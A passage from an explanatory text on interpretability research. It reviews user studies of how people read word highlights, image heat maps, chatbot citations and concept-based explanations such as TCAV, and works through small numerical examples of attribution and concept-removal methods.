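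One classifier was a linear model that counted words, and the other was BERT, a neural network that processes each word together with its context. The table shows how much people's edits lowered the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Highlights during practice | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | its own word weights | 21.3 | 8.9 |
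| BERT | none | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | weights from a linear imitator | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT | the imitator's weights and 40 cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

For the linear model, people who had practised with the word weights scored 3 points higher on the test than those who hadn't. The researchers call this difference significant, but in their table it falls just short of the usual threshold. For BERT, Integrated Gradients helped while people could see it but made no clear difference afterwards. LIME didn't help at either stage.

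About half of people's first edits fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if the edits had been spread evenly, so they were paying attention to the highlights. They apparently used the colours to decide what to change in the review in front of them, but learned little that they could apply to the next one.

A simpler model trained to copy BERT's answers did help people, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of new reviews. People who saw the simpler model's weights and the 20 words most typical of each label lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on the test. Those words applied to all the reviews, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients explained one review at a time.

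No kind of highlighting made people significantly better at guessing the label that BERT or the linear model would give, and every group was right only 53% to 61% of the time. It is useful to know a few words that affect the output, but they show only a small part of how the classifier decides.

Highlights can persuade people even while teaching them very little. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used reviews from the same collection and a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. They had 80 people in each condition decide which reviews were fake. When people saw the classifier's answer with its most heavily weighted words highlighted, they went along with the answer 78.7% of the time. When the same number of words were highlighted at random, people did so 73.4% of the time, significantly more than when they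 saw the answer alone.

Lai and Tan call this measure trust, but it only records agreement with the classifier. The classifier was usually right, so following it was a good strategy, and people's accuracy rose from 61.9% with its answer alone to 72.5% with the real highlights. The extra 5 points of agreement for real highlights also suggest that people got something from the words themselves. But random highlights give people no reason to agree. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), an early version of the emotion gauge moved at random while people wrote. Springer and Whittaker report that users can find even such output moderately accurate.

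### Sources and highlights in chatbot answers

These classifiers are all old by now, and the numbers for particular ones, such as the 23.6 points for BERT, may not apply to the large language models behind today's chatbots. The results on colour should still hold, since Schuff and colleagues got most of theirs using random scores, without a model.

User studies of chatbots from 2025 and 2026 have mainly examined the sources shown with an answer. Unlike a word's attribution score, a source helps a reader check whether the answer is true. These studies measured trust and checking, so they can show whether people still find irrelevant evidence persuasive, but not which concepts people think a chatbot has.

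People still find it persuasive. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, much as random highlights did in Lai and Tan's study. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the bad ones, but participants chose whether to check, so suspicious people may also have checked more.

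*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found that sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when questions were subjective.

More detailed evidence can lower people's stated trust in an answer without much changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that matches the claims in an answer with claims and evidence in the source papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They were short of time, and the system was slow and complicated.

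Simpler help may be more practical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a relevant passage from the source judged an AI's answers about as well as people who had the full text. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) similarly asked for direct excerpts from sources to make checking easier. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface that only signals that an answer has sources may create "false reassurance", though this is a concern rather than a finding.

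Some chatbot highlights look like feature attributions but aren't. *HoT* (2025) describes a way of prompting a language model to repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, and then to tag the parts of its answer that rely on them. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights. The highlights can help a reader compare the answer with the question, but the model writes the tags as part of its reply, and nobody calculates how much any fact affected the answer. The model could tag a fact that had no effect on the answer, or fail to tag one that did.

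## Reading highlighted image regions

Unlike a highlighted word, a highlighted patch of a photograph has no name until a viewer gives it one. People see whole objects and their parts, so they call the patch a "beak" or a "wheel", although the method has only scored pixels.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network that labels trains. On a photograph of a train, the heat map marks the lines underneath it, and the researchers suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. On another photograph, which the network wrongly labels "train", the map marks some edges near the bottom that look like rails. "Rails" is a person's word for what the map marks in both photographs. "Long lines near the bottom of the picture" would fit just as well, but it would lead to different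 predictions about how the network would label a photograph of a fence.

### Properties with no place of their own

A heat map has one score for each position, so it can only show differences between positions. It can't separate properties that occur at the same position, such as colour, texture and contrast.

Some of these properties belong to one part of the picture. A beak's yellow color and hooked shape are in the same place, so both produce the same highlighted region, as with the two beak models. Other properties, such as overall brightness, belong to the whole picture, so they have no specific region to highlight.

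For example, a photograph might be divided into 100 patches that all have a brightness of 0.8, and a model's "daytime" score might be the average brightness. Blacking out one patch lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.792, so every patch gets an attribution of 0.008 and the map is an even tint. Another model could output 0.9 when the average brightness is above 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Blacking out any single patch leaves its output at 0.9, so masking gives every patch a score of zero. Shapley values computed against an all-black picture would divide the 0.8 difference between the two outputs equally among the patches, producing the even tint again. Both models depend only on brightness, but nobody could learn that from these maps.

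Contrast can be even more misleading. It is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so a model that responds to it may produce a map with bright edges. The edges in a photograph are mostly the outlines of things, so a viewer looking at the map for a photograph of a horse will probably say that the model recognises the horse's outline.

Maps also can't highlight something that is missing from the image. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that when their network failed to detect an animal, the map usually highlighted very little. For example, if the network missed a horse because tall grass hid its legs, there would be no leg pixels to highlight.

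A direct way to test whether a property affects a model's prediction is to change that property across the whole image and run the model again. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) does this in small steps and measures how the prediction changes, including for a skin-lesion classifier with a known bias.

### Predicting what a network will miss

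Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether heat maps help people predict a network's answers. They trained a network to find 20 kinds of object in photographs, and deliberately left it less accurate than it could have been. They then gave 64 people with technical backgrounds the same 14 test photographs, seven to test detection of cats and seven of horses. For each photograph, people predicted whether the network would detect the animal and listed two or three features they thought it was sensitive to. The network was right about only six of the 14. It missed the animal in four and detected one that wasn't there in the other four.

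Participants saw each test photograph alongside 12 similar photographs from the network's training set and the network's answers for those 12. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to give each pixel a share of it. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples to a new picture.

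People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra photograph out of 14 per person. The maps made no difference to people's confidence. Half of the participants also saw the network's numerical scores for the examples, which had no significant effect on accuracy.

Most of the mistakes came from expecting the network to be right when it was wrong. Across all the groups, people correctly predicted the network's output for 79% of the photographs it classified correctly, but for only 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right 43% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found that people tend to expect a classifier to give the true label.

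The maps had a much larger effect on the features people listed. The researchers sorted these into features that a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, fur or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour and blur. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those listed by people who didn't. For horses, people who saw maps named legs, tail, outline and belly much more often, and background and colour less often.

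These figures are shares of what each person wrote, so when one share rises the other has to fall. Alqaraawi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the maps drew people's attention away from general attributes. No one removed the legs from a photograph to see whether the network still detected the horse, so the study shows that maps lead people to name parts, but not how many of those names were right.

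Even a correct name for the highlighted feature may not help much in predicting what the network will do with another photograph. Someone who knows that the legs mattered in a side view of a horse still has to guess how the network will classify a horse facing the camera. The map also doesn't show how far the score would fall without the legs.

### The caption and the cab

Nobody knew what the network in that study relied on, so nobody could mark people's lists as right or wrong. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built networks for which they could find out. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a picture of a cab might have the word "cab" at the bottom. One network learned from photographs whose captions were always right, and another from photographs whose captions were random words. When the researchers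 removed the captions from the test photographs, the networks could still recognise cabs, which showed that they had relied on the picture more than on the caption.

Fifty people recruited online looked at heat maps from one of these two networks. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two attribution methods. In each task, they saw four photographs with their heat maps and rated, on separate ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption had been to the model.

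Participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, people who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions judged the caption more important, although that network had relied mainly on the picture. Those who saw maps from the other network noticed no clear difference. Participants were about as likely to rate themselves "very confident" when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one attribution method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

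People failed even though the task didn't involve concepts and only required them to compare two areas that anyone could see. One possible reason is that a caption is small and has sharp edges, so a few bright pixels make it stand out, while the importance of the cab is spread over a much larger area.

The test was small, and it appeared in a paper that introduced a competing method, TCAV. This method measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that someone defines with example pictures. Kim and colleagues found that TCAV's scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. But they didn't show those scores to the 50 people, so the experiment can't establish whether people would have interpreted them any better.

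### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

People often recommend heat maps for catching models that get the right answer for a bad reason. One such reason is a *spurious signal*, something in the training images that correlates with the right answer but is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of young children. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps reveal such a signal to someone who doesn't know about it.

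They added a signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of training pictures. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

In the study's human experiment, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the flawed classifier.

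| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions and heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

People who saw the maps gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a 3, the middle of the scale. The maps made them less favorable toward the flawed classifier, but not enough to reject it. Adding a warning didn't lower that median any further. The only group with a median below 3 had both a warning and TCAV scores, and TCAV can only find a signal that someone has thought to test.

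Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps themselves. They added a tag to pictures, computed maps for flawed and normal networks, and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one in which only the tag lights up. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical, and the researchers treat anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for SmoothGrad, the method used for the maps that people saw, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture:

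| Pictures | Flawed network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly for networks that didn't rely on it. These networks may still have responded to it slightly, because the researchers' test for a normal network counted only changes in its answer. But a viewer can't tell from a bright tag whether the response is slight or a serious flaw. The maps also can't highlight the tag in pictures that don't contain it.

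The maps helped least with the blurred background, even for networks that relied on it. The blur occupied a region of the image, everything behind the subject, but people don't think of blur as an object. Someone who saw the background highlighted would probably name the grass or the fence instead.

### Why the wolves were easier

Ribeiro and colleagues reported the best-known success for heat maps in their paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. In one, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. At first, ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted,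 only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations helped a lot, but this flaw was easy to find. Snow is large and visible, and everyone knows that it isn't part of a wolf. It is also separate from the animal, so the highlighted patches were obviously in the wrong place. If the flaw were in how the network handles fur, the explanation would highlight the fur, which would look sensible. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that this was a simple classifier with two classes and an obvious bias, so the result may not apply to a network that recognises many kinds of object.

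The study's design may also have contributed to the result, because the same students judged the classifier before and after seeing the explanations. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations. None of them judged a sound classifier, so the study didn't measure how often a highlighted background would have made them suspect one. The bright tags on the normal networks' maps suggest that people would suspect sound models for this reason.

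The students, like a pathologist who sees a tissue fold highlighted, only had to notice that the classifier's answer depended on the wrong pixels. People supplied the name "snow", and the classifier might respond to any large pale area. If so, it would also call a husky on a white beach a wolf, which someone who believed it had a concept of snow wouldn't expect.

### Similar pictures and ready-made names

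A display can also provide the name instead of leaving that to the viewer. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tried this with mushrooms, where trusting a wrong answer can be fatal. In an online game, 501 people saw photographs with an AI's species predictions and decided which mushrooms to pick for a stew.

One group saw only the predictions, and another also saw Grad-CAM heat maps. A third saw the most similar training picture for each predicted species. The last group saw labeled maps. To make these, the researchers found the units in the network that mattered most to each prediction, labeled each one with a mushroom part or other concept, and showed where in the picture it was active.

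The similar pictures improved people's decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM maps might be less useful to ordinary users than people expect. The explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to trust a correct prediction or to doubt a wrong one. For example, a Grad-CAM map that highlights only the background gives people a reason to doubt the prediction.

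The idea of adding names came from an earlier experiment at an arts festival in Linz, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. The team's account, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, reports that Grad-CAM maps and similar pictures together helped these visitors decide correctly. But in conversation afterwards, most people seemed to have found the maps hard to understand, and many had mainly looked at the pictures.

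Similar pictures are easy to read, and viewers can also use them without any theory about what the network has learned. They can compare two whole mushrooms and notice that they look different. To use a named map, they have to trust that the researchers' label is right. The experiment measured whether people picked the right mushrooms, so it can't show whether the names made people's beliefs about the network more accurate or just made people more confident in them.

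### Doctors and heat maps

Doctors can name much finer details than other viewers, so they can read more into a bright region. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. In one case it correctly identified Noonan syndrome, and the map highlighted the area around the eyes. An expert on the research team commented that the map "helps emphasize the downslanting palpebral fissures", which are eye openings that slope downwards, a classic sign of the syndrome. But the map marked only where the eyes were. It would have been just as bright if the network had responded to the distance between the eyes or the shape of the lids.

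The researchers asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 faces, choosing between five syndromes and "unaffected". The geneticists diagnosed each face without help and then again with the AI's predictions, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong for a third of the faces. Eighteen of the geneticists saw only the predicted probabilities. The other 13 also saw heat maps, along with total scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

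The probabilities alone produced a net gain of about one correct diagnosis per 18 faces. With the maps added, the gain was about half a diagnosis. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear whether the maps helped or hurt. When the AI was wrong, both groups got worse by about one diagnosis in five. The map viewers' confidence fell a little further in those cases, which would be useful if a larger study confirmed it. On a scale from −2 (not useful) to +2 (very useful), the map viewers rated the probabilities 0.54 on average and the maps −0.44.

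Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with feature attributions. They found that attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of an AI system but rarely improved their decisions. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Of the changes they made because of the maps, 31% were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency doctors saw Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses.

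The review's findings about opinions call for some caution. It reports that a study of face analysis by 31 geneticists, apparently the one by Sümer and colleagues, found favourable views of the maps, but the ratings in that paper were negative. The review also rates only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

Heat maps don't always persuade experts. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists evaluated heat maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic", and five said they fully distrusted the model. They wanted maps that pointed to particular anatomy, but more precise maps could make over-attribution more likely, because the radiologists could then name a specific structure as the model's concept.

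A map that highlights the right spot isn't strong evidence that the model used what is there. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a map may overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or how software prepared it, rather than because the model used the lesion. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examined chest X-rays from three sites and concluded that overlap between the map and the finding doctors had marked should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

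### Maps for a word that someone typed

With some newer models, the user supplies a word or phrase before seeing the map. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and software can then show which regions contributed to that score. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, gives the example of Franz von Stuck's painting *Adam and Eve* with the prompt "snake". The map marks in red the regions most strongly associated with that word.

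A person chose the word "snake" for this map, and the software would also compute a map for "rope" or "danger". Someone who sees the map above the caption "snake" may well say that CLIP found the snake. To learn how specific the map is to snakes, they would need to compare it with maps for other words.

Schneider tested seven attribution methods on nearly 2,000 artworks in which people had drawn boxes around saints, angels and symbolic objects. She drew a box around the largest bright area of each attribution map and counted a success if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. The best method succeeded 29% of the time on one collection and 52% on the other. For small objects, its success rates were only 9% and 21%. These figures are on the high side because she set the brightness cut-off at the level that worked best for each method.

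A failure here could mean that the method produced a poor map or that CLIP doesn't connect the word with that object in paintings, and you can't tell which from the map alone. Schneider also surveyed people trained in art history, and concludes that the maps capture some aspects of human interpretation but depend on how stable the category is ("saint" may be harder to define than "beard", for example).

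### What a viewer may safely say about a bright region

If the map comes from masking, a viewer can describe the edit and its result, for example that the grey patch over the beak lowered the goldfinch score. The viewer can call the covered area "the beak" because the word only gives a location, as "top left" would.

For maps made with gradients, Grad-CAM or similar methods, the safer claim is that the method gave the area a high score. The model may not rely much on that area, as the bright tags on normal networks showed. A stronger claim requires editing the area and rerunning the model.

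| Bright region | What viewers tend to say | What they may safely say |
|---|---|---|
| Lines under a train | "It recognises trains by their rails." | "The area under the train got a high score for 'train' in this photograph." |
| Snow behind a wolf | "It has learned what snow looks like." | "The score for 'wolf' depended on the background here." |
| A hospital's tag | "The network is cheating." | "The tag got a high score, so someone should remove it and run the network again." |
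| The eyes in a photograph of a patient | "It noticed that the eyes slant downwards." | "The area around the eyes got a high score for this syndrome." |
| A snake in a painting | "It found the snake." | "This area contributed to the score for the word 'snake', which a person typed." |

The statement about the wolf assumes that someone has covered the background and seen the score fall. Each of these statements applies only to its own photograph and is not evidence that the model's answer is right.

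Dark regions need the same care, because an area's low score doesn't show that the model ignored it. If the whole map is dark or evenly tinted, the output may still depend on brightness, contrast or blur. Viewers can usually check this quickly by brightening, sharpening or blurring the entire photograph and running the model again.

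## Testing whether the model represents the concept

"It knows what a beak is" is too vague to test as it stands. Someone who can run the model and inspect its internal activity can replace it with four questions:

1. Does the output change in the right way when somebody edits the beak?
2. Does the model's internal activity carry the information that a photograph contains a beak?
3. Does the output depend on that part of the activity?
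4. What in the photograph triggers it?

Anyone with new pictures and a way to run the model can investigate the first question, including a buyer of a commercial product. Investigating the other three requires access to the numbers inside the model.

### Editing the part

The grey beak and the yellow leaf distinguished the two beak models because each edit changed one property without changing the other. Someone can make further edits in the same way, such as recolouring the beak, giving it a heron's shape, moving it to the bird's tail, or painting it out and filling in the feathers behind it.

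The results need careful interpretation because the score is for "goldfinch", not "beak". Goldfinches don't have blue beaks, so a blue beak should lower the score even if the model recognises it as a beak. Pasting the tip of a carrot over the beak is more informative. If the score stays at 0.90, the model doesn't distinguish a beak from a carrot in that position. Edits can quite easily refute the claim that the model represents the concept, but they can't establish it, because a model could pass every edit someone tried and fail the next one.

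A single edit can also mislead, since almost any change to a picture moves the score a little. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, measured this with computer-drawn pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, and the two differ in how far out along the body one pair of legs sits. Where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies in the training pictures were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the network could improve its predictions by learning colour too. The drawing program could change one attribute without changing anything else, which is very hard to do with a photograph.

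| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | How well the edit predicts the change in score (R², from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the shape of the blocks flipped only slightly more answers than bending the body did. But as the last column shows, changing the shape pushed the score in a fairly predictable direction, while bending the body raised it in some pictures and lowered it in others. To test for a beak, one can make the same edit to many photographs and check whether the score moves the same way each time. It also helps to recolour something irrelevant, such as a piece of branch the size of the beak, to see how much the score moves after any edit.

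### Reading the concept from the model's activity

At each layer, a network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, its activity at that layer. A *concept vector* is a direction in this activity that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Kim and colleagues derive one as follows:

1. Collect some photographs that show the concept, say 30 with beaks, and a batch of random photographs.
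2. Run them all through the network and record the activity at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its boundary is flat, and the concept vector v is the direction at right angles to it, on the side of the beaks.
4. Check the classifier on photographs that it hasn't seen.

If the classifier fails on new photographs, v is useless. If it succeeds, the activity contains something that distinguishes the beak photographs from the rest. In the networks Kim and colleagues examined, such classifiers recognised colours well from any layer, but recognised objects and people better from later layers.

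The *TCAV score* then measures whether moving along v would raise the score for a class. For one photograph x, take the gradient of the goldfinch score with respect to each number in the activity, multiply it by the matching number in v, and add up the results:

S(x) = gradient of the goldfinch score at x · v

S(x) is the rate at which the goldfinch score rises as the activity moves a tiny step in the beak direction. The TCAV score is the share of goldfinch photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

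In an invented example, a layer has only two numbers and the classifier gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The last column of the table uses (0.8, −0.6), a direction unrelated to beaks.

| Goldfinch photograph | Gradient | S(x) along v | S(x) along the unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |

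Four of the five values along v are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. But the unrelated direction also scores 0.8, and its opposite would score 0.2. Random directions average 0.5, but a single one can score much higher or lower.

Kim and colleagues guard against this by deriving the vector many times, typically 500, each with a different batch of random photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In their study of zebras, the concept "dotted" had a high score at one layer but failed the t-test, while "striped" was the most important concept wherever the vectors passed.

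The test is fairly easy to pass, though. If scores vary by about 0.2 from run to run, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is enough. The score also depends only on how often S(x) is positive, so a concept that raises every goldfinch score very slightly gets a perfect 1. It's worth checking the sizes of S(x) too, and scoring some vectors derived from sets of random photographs.

TCAV can reveal real problems when used carefully. Kim and colleagues tested it on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model often gave grade 2 to patients who had grade 1, so the score pointed to a likely reason for the mistake.

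### What a concept vector can miss or mix up

The beak example has a flaw that many concept vectors share. Every photograph of a beak also shows a bird, and most random photographs don't, so a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting feathers. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they derived a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to "CEO" were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

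The remedy is to choose the comparison photographs instead of drawing them at random. Kim and colleagues do this for textures by comparing stripes with dots and meshes. For beaks, the comparison group should contain contrast cases such as birds with their heads turned away, carrots, and coat hooks.

The vector found for a concept also depends on the photo collection used to derive it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues derived vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once from each of two labelled collections. Both sets of vectors separated the concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also have a similarity close to 0. So there may be many directions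 that separate pictures of dogs from other pictures, and no good reason to call one of them the network's concept of a dog.

When they trained linear classifiers to find objects such as toilets and bathtubs from a network's activity, the objects were usually harder to recognise than the scenes. On a scale adjusted for how rare each category is, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. All five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder to recognise than bathrooms. This casts doubt on the idea that a network first finds the toilet and the bathtub and then concludes "bathroom". If it can identify the room more reliably than the toilet, it probably isn't relying on the toilet in the way the explanation implies.

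Failing to find a concept vector is only weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a network that sorts tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose its activity puts the four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one animal from the others, but no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. A linear classifier therefore can't find "striped", even though the network's activity distinguishes striped animals from plain ones.

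Their solution is a classifier with a curved boundary, which marks out a region of activity for the concept instead of a direction. In their experiments, it described the concepts substantially more accurately than a direction did. However, a flexible classifier may do some of the recognising itself. With enough flexibility, it could find beaks in the raw pixels, which are not the model's representation of a beak. A linear classifier is less likely to have this problem, which is a reason to try it first.

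### Removing the concept

A network might encode the colour of the sky accurately but never use it to identify birds. Jacovi and colleagues note that methods that only look for a concept in a network's activity don't show whether the network uses it, and they cite other methods that remove the concept and check whether the decision changes.

With a concept vector, the simplest removal subtracts the part of the activity that lies along v:

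h′ = h − (h · v) v

If a photograph's activity is h = (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component in the beak direction. The later layers then compute a new goldfinch score from h′. A large fall in the score is evidence that those layers were using the component along v, provided that removing a random direction has much less effect.

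Achtibat and colleagues tried removal on a photograph of a safe that a widely used image classifier had labelled correctly. The heat map highlighted a band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. They found the 20 channels that contributed most in that band, set them to zero one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark channels helped, but the network could recognise the safe without them. A viewer might easily have concluded from the heat map that the network needed the watermark.

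*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper by Kumar and Ahuja, gives two objections to this kind of experiment. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting part of the network's activity to zero may leave some of the concept behind or damage a different one. Second, the altered activity may be unlike anything a real picture produces, so the network's response may be meaningless. The small example above has this problem, because the removal produced a value of −1.08 and in many networks the activity at this stage is never negative.

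Achtibat and colleagues give an example of the first objection. One of the watermark channels, number 361, responds to fine white lines. The network uses it for lettering on pictures of safes, whistles and can openers, but also for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs. Deleting it to remove the watermark will also make pumas harder to recognise. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network only for the classes where the channel does harm.

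If removing channels doesn't change the output, that isn't conclusive either, because the remaining channels may carry the same information. Channels that look like duplicates may also affect the output differently. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons. Those for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse. Removing the whole group would combine these effects and hide both.

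### What triggers it: heads, wings and legs

Suppose a vector separates photographs with beaks from well-chosen photographs without them, and removing the vector lowers the goldfinch score. We still need to find out what in the photographs activates the vector.

An ordinary heat map is little help with birds. Achtibat and colleagues found that maps almost always point to the head or upper body, whatever the species. Their method, *concept relevance propagation*, splits such a map into one map per channel. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's share of the output score among the units that fed into it:

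share passed to i from j = (i's contribution to j ÷ total contribution to j) × j's share

If unit j has a share of 0.4, and it received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, its share is divided in proportion, so they get 0.3 and 0.1. Concept relevance propagation divides shares in the same way but keeps only what passes through a chosen channel. The values in the resulting map add up to that channel's contribution to the score. The researchers name a channel from the pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction, rather than those in which it was most active, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction.

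For the Northern Flicker, the plain map made the head look most important. The separate maps placed the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels there, but they also placed two "dots" channels on the body and a channel for longer dots and stripes on the wings. A reader who concluded from the plain map that the model recognises the flicker by its head would have missed the dotted texture, which contributed most to the prediction. The plain map also did not show that the model used red in the tail feathers as well as on the head.

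These channels are also evidence that some networks have internal detectors for parts, or something close to them. The "black eyes" channel also responds to the eyes of cats and dogs, as one would expect of a concept that applies across many cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found some single units with stable names, such as one that was labelled as a bus using either photo collection. But "red spot" is a colour and a shape, not a part of a bird, and channel 361 shows that an apparent part detector may detect thin white lines instead.

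The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* choose its concepts in advance. The model first predicts those concepts, for example "wing pattern: striped", and then predicts the bird's species from those predictions alone. This seems to avoid the problem of finding concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined such models using photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. They made heat maps for the concepts instead of the species. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods they tried marked the leg for "leg colour".

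They caution that existing heat-map methods may be badly suited to these models, so the fault may lie with the maps. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the exercise with layer-wise relevance propagation and got similar results. The colour spread over most of the bird and was often strongest on the eyes. In a photograph of a wren, the maps for a brown crown and for pointed wings looked much alike. On average, the brightest point was about 100 pixels from the correct part, in pictures 299 pixels wide. Similar results from a second method make it less likely that the first was faulty, but both methods produce heat maps, so both may be badly suited to these models.

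Furby and colleagues suggest a plausible cause in the training data. The pictures were labelled by species rather than individually, so every picture of a species had the same leg colour label, even if the legs were out of sight. Male and female mallards had identical labels although they look different. A model trained on such labels can get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its head. One of their models predicted about 97% of the concept labels correctly, but we can't tell from that figure whether it saw the legs or guessed their colour. Hiding the legs and checking whether the prediction changes would be a better test, and Furby and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind as future work.

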